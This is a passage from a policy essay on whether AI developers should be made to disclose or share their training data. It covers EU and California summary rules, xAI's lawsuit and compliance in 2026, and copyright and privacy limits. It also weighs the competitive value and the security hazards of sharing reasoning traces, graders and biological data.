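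Open Future points to the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as a solution. The framework has three tiers of openness, and data sharing is one of the main differences between them. A mandate could also use tiers, requiring developers to describe all their training data but release only the datasets they can legally share.

### What the EU and California require

| Disclosure | What others get | What the developer can keep |
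|---|---|---|
| California summary | General facts in 12 categories, including sources, size, copyright status and dates of collection | In practice, the names of the datasets |
| EU summary | Names of large public datasets, the main websites crawled, and broad size ranges | The exact mix, the methods of selection and most details of private data |
| Data information | A full description, the selection and filtering methods, and lists of data that others can obtain | The datasets themselves |
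| Full datasets | The data, ready to use | The reasons for choosing it, unless an order covers them too |

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Providers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of a given type, such as text or images. If they crawled the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

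The Commission deliberately left out much of what a competitor would want. A provider that licenses data from rightsholders needs to state only that it has such licences and what types of data they cover. It doesn't have to reveal the proportions of different sources or how it selected data to make the model more capable. For text, the highest size range is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer that used 15 trillion would tick the same box as one that used 200 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the Commission replaced the precise figures it had proposed with these ranges.

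The Commission expects some benefit to competition. Providers must name any publicly available model whose outputs they trained on, and say whether they used data from their own customers. These disclosures could help a company find out whether a rival had distilled its model, or whether its supplier was training on its requests. They would do little to help the company train a competing model.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems made available to the public since January 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of training data but doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reports industry concerns that detailed disclosures would help competitors reverse engineer a developer's training strategy.

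The first disclosures gave competitors little useful information. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs, which explain that the company uses trillions of tokens of public data, partners' data, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data written by AI models).

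Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that forced disclosure would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found xAI's claim about its property too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. On November 18 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

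The weakness of xAI's argument is that the law requires so little disclosure. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company with a new way to choose data, which could say that it filters its data without revealing how. A law that required data information could not be defended this way, because the company would have to disclose the method itself. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as protected property, so an American legislature that wanted full descriptions might have to pay developers for them, or limit the duty to future models so that developers knew about it before they invested.

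### How developers complied in 2026

Compliance with the EU rule started slowly. Providers of new models have had to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce the rule until August 2, 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published one, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*.

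More summaries appeared as the deadline approached, but not all of them were useful. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which dated version, so nobody could check which pages they had trained on. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but lacked it.

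OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a completed form can reveal little. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl. The template requires a list of the main domains, but OpenAI instead describes kinds of websites, such as patent repositories and government resources. The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

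The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had published no summary. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines of that size are enough to make a provider fill in the missing domains, but even a fully completed summary would omit information that the template doesn't require.

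Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a more detailed list of contents wouldn't be enough, because it can't show why the developer chose them. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers discover pages or which they collect first, and these choices can favour older, well-linked websites in English. Orr is mainly concerned with holding companies accountable for harm, but a competitor would want the same information. The Definition partly meets this objection by requiring developers to explain how they selected their data and to provide the filtering code.

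### Models that meet the Definition

When volunteers tested the Definition in 2024, five models or model families passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results were part of the drafting process and don't certify any model.

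Ai2's Olmo 3 and the Swiss public model Apertus are more recent candidates, since their developers have published weights, training code and data. The AI Accountability Lab gave Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, so a public consortium filled in the EU's form far better than much richer companies did.

Leading models fall far short of the Definition. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, code and data information of their best models secret. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, but the AI Accountability Lab's list includes no training data summary from Moonshot. Fully open models are also much smaller. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and the largest version of the first Apertus has 70 billion, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

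Openness accounts for only part of the gap. Nonprofits and public bodies have less money for chips and researchers, whatever they disclose. But a developer that intends to publish its data also has less to train on, because it can't use a publisher's archive that it has no right to pass on. The fully open models show that a developer can disclose everything and still make something useful, but not that a company could do so and stay ahead of its rivals.

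### Who could use a description, and who needs the data

The contract-review company doesn't plan to train a base model, so it doesn't need the datasets. A description of them could still help it choose a supplier. If one model's data included millions of commercial contracts and another's had almost none, the company would know which to test first. It could also check whether the data covers its clients' languages or includes sources that might lead to a copyright dispute. A well-completed EU summary would include some of this information.

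A rival laboratory could do much more with data information. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data saved more computing than better methods did, and much of the improvement in data comes from choosing what to keep and what to discard. A rival that knew the leader's choices could apply them to the same public archives. It would also learn which companies had sold data to the leader and could try to buy from them. It would still have to obtain the data itself, just as Google's competitors have to fetch the web pages on the list that Google must give them.

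Rebuilding a dataset from a list has become harder as pages disappear and more websites block crawlers. Copies of Common Crawl remain available, but a developer's own crawl may contain pages that nobody else can now collect, so a laboratory would benefit from having the data itself. Copying the data would be easier than training on it. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes and fit on three large hard drives, but training a model on that text would still cost millions of dollars.

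Full datasets would therefore be most useful to well-funded laboratories and to academic researchers who study small models. Both groups would benefit most from data that only the developer holds, but the law makes much of it difficult to share.

### Copyright, licences and personal data

A developer may have the right to train on a book but no right to give copies to its competitors. The Open Source Initiative notes that laws that permit training often limit resharing, and that the rules can differ between countries. A work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. An order to hand over full datasets would therefore affect authors and publishers who had done nothing wrong and weren't parties to the case.

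Copyright also gives developers a reason to say as little as possible about their training data because, as Orr points out, rightsholders can use a detailed list of sources to work out whom to sue. A legislature that wanted better descriptions could let developers give them in confidence to approved competitors or a regulator, though publishers would object that this would hide possible infringement from them.

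Licensed data raises a separate problem. If a news publisher sold its archive to one developer at a price set for one customer, an order to share the archive would give the publisher's product away to others. Forbidding exclusive licences would be fairer, because a rival could then buy the same archive. The judgment against Google similarly barred exclusive terms in contracts for default placement. A small laboratory might still be unable to afford the archive.

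Privacy makes users' conversations hard to share. OpenAI states that it may train on people's ChatGPT and Codex sessions, subject to their settings and opt-outs. These sessions show what people want from a model and where it fails, and a new developer has few of its own. But a long conversation about a divorce or an illness can identify someone even without a name. The Commission's method for search data, which deletes long and unusual queries, would also remove most of what makes conversations useful. Judge Mehta avoided the issue by refusing to make Google share any user data used to train Gemini, but a court that found such data decisive would have to address it.

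### Examples, traces, ratings and graders

It isn't always clear which training material a duty to disclose data would cover. The word "data" suggests text that a developer collected before training began, but much of the later training now uses material that developers create themselves.

Model-written examples, the simplest case, are training data under both the Definition and the EU template. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and says it also used specialised internal and third-party models. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), published under California's law, mentions only "synthetic distilled data". To recreate the examples, a competitor would need the prompts, the rules for discarding bad answers, and permission to train on the outputs, as well as the model's name.

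Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, add the most capability for their size. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition to 47%. Fine-tuning the same model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a stronger model, raised it to 72.6%. Most of those examples were reasoning traces.

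Such training is also cheap. If the 800,000 examples average 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them takes about 530 chip-hours by the formula used earlier for training costs, or $1,600 at $3 per chip-hour. The test was narrow and both models are old, but the mechanism hasn't changed. An order to publish a leading model's traces would give rivals the reasoning text that developers now hide to prevent distillation.

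The traces that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning are a less obvious case. They are training data, because training uses them to adjust the weights, but a skilled person with the starting weights, the tasks and the training code could produce new ones. Withholding the traces would make a competitor use more computing time but wouldn't prevent it from building an equivalent system, whereas withholding the tasks might.

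The Definition's requirement to describe labelling procedures covers human ratings of answers, and the EU template has a section for human-labelled data. These ratings affect a model's manner and judgement more than its knowledge. They become less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a comparison of two poor answers if it would no longer write either one. Expert ratings stay useful for longer if the experts explain their reasons.

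The tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning don't fit neatly under "data" or "code". Suppose the contract-review company wants to train a model to find conflicts between clauses. The company needs contracts with known conflicts, which are data, and a grader to check the model's answers. The grader could be a short program, which is code, or another AI model, which has its own weights. If the model can open files and search old contracts as it works, the company also needs a simulated office.

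The Definition's requirement for the complete training code should cover a grading program and the simulated office, although its examples mention neither. Whether it covers a grading model's weights is debatable. The EU template includes feedback from AI models and data that people create for reinforcement learning, but it has no obvious place for a grading program. In its entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work, but it doesn't give the number of tasks, the professions or the grading method.

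Good tasks and graders may be worth more to a rival than any other part of the training data, because the rival can reuse them on every new model it makes. They are also expensive to replace. If a lawyer charging $150 an hour needs two hours to write and check each task, 5,000 tasks cost $1.5 million. A rival given only a description would know what to commission but would still have to pay the lawyers. An order meant to help rivals with the later stages of training should therefore explicitly list tasks, graders and simulated environments, so that a judge doesn't have to decide whether they count as data.

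### How far the danger would spread

Releasing ordinary web text would add very little danger, because most of it is already public and building a capable model from it would take millions of dollars' worth of computing. The risk is greater for a few kinds of data that are rare, cheap to use or selected for being dangerous.

Fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces takes little computing. If a developer had trained its model to break into simulated networks, the traces of successful attempts would show each step of an attack, and a criminal could fine-tune an open-weight model on them with a few hundred chip-hours. The tasks and simulated networks would be harder to exploit, since reinforcement learning takes more skill and computing, but a well-funded group could do it. An order could require a developer to share traces about contracts or mathematics and exempt those about hacking and biology.

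Records of what a developer filtered out are a less obvious danger. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from their models' training data, and a list of the removed documents would show an attacker what to read. The Definition doesn't require such a list, because it covers data the developer used. But it does require the filtering code, which anyone could run on the same public archive to find the removed documents. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate issue, so the Definition has no exception for hazardous material. A mandate based on it would need one, which could let developers give their hazard filters to an independent tester instead of releasing them publicly.

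Specialised scientific data can matter more than either, because a model may learn things from it that no textbook contains. In February 2025 the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, along with its code and data. As a precaution, they kept the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Later that year, other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting the sequences of viruses it hadn't seen. It could also pick out coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance.

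The precaution was weak because the missing genomes were public, so anyone could put them back. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University published a proposal in *Science* that focuses on new data instead. It would sort biological data into security levels, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories, and leave most data open. The strictest controls would apply to measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Approved scientists would work with those measurements in secure computing environments.

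The proposal could delay vaccine design, which uses the same measurements, if approval is slow. It also depends on experts agreeing in advance on which results are dangerous. Still, it seems a better basis for an exemption than a developer's own judgement. A court that ordered the release of full datasets could exempt data at the upper levels and have an independent reviewer check the developer's classification, to prevent the developer from withholding its best commercial data by calling it hazardous.
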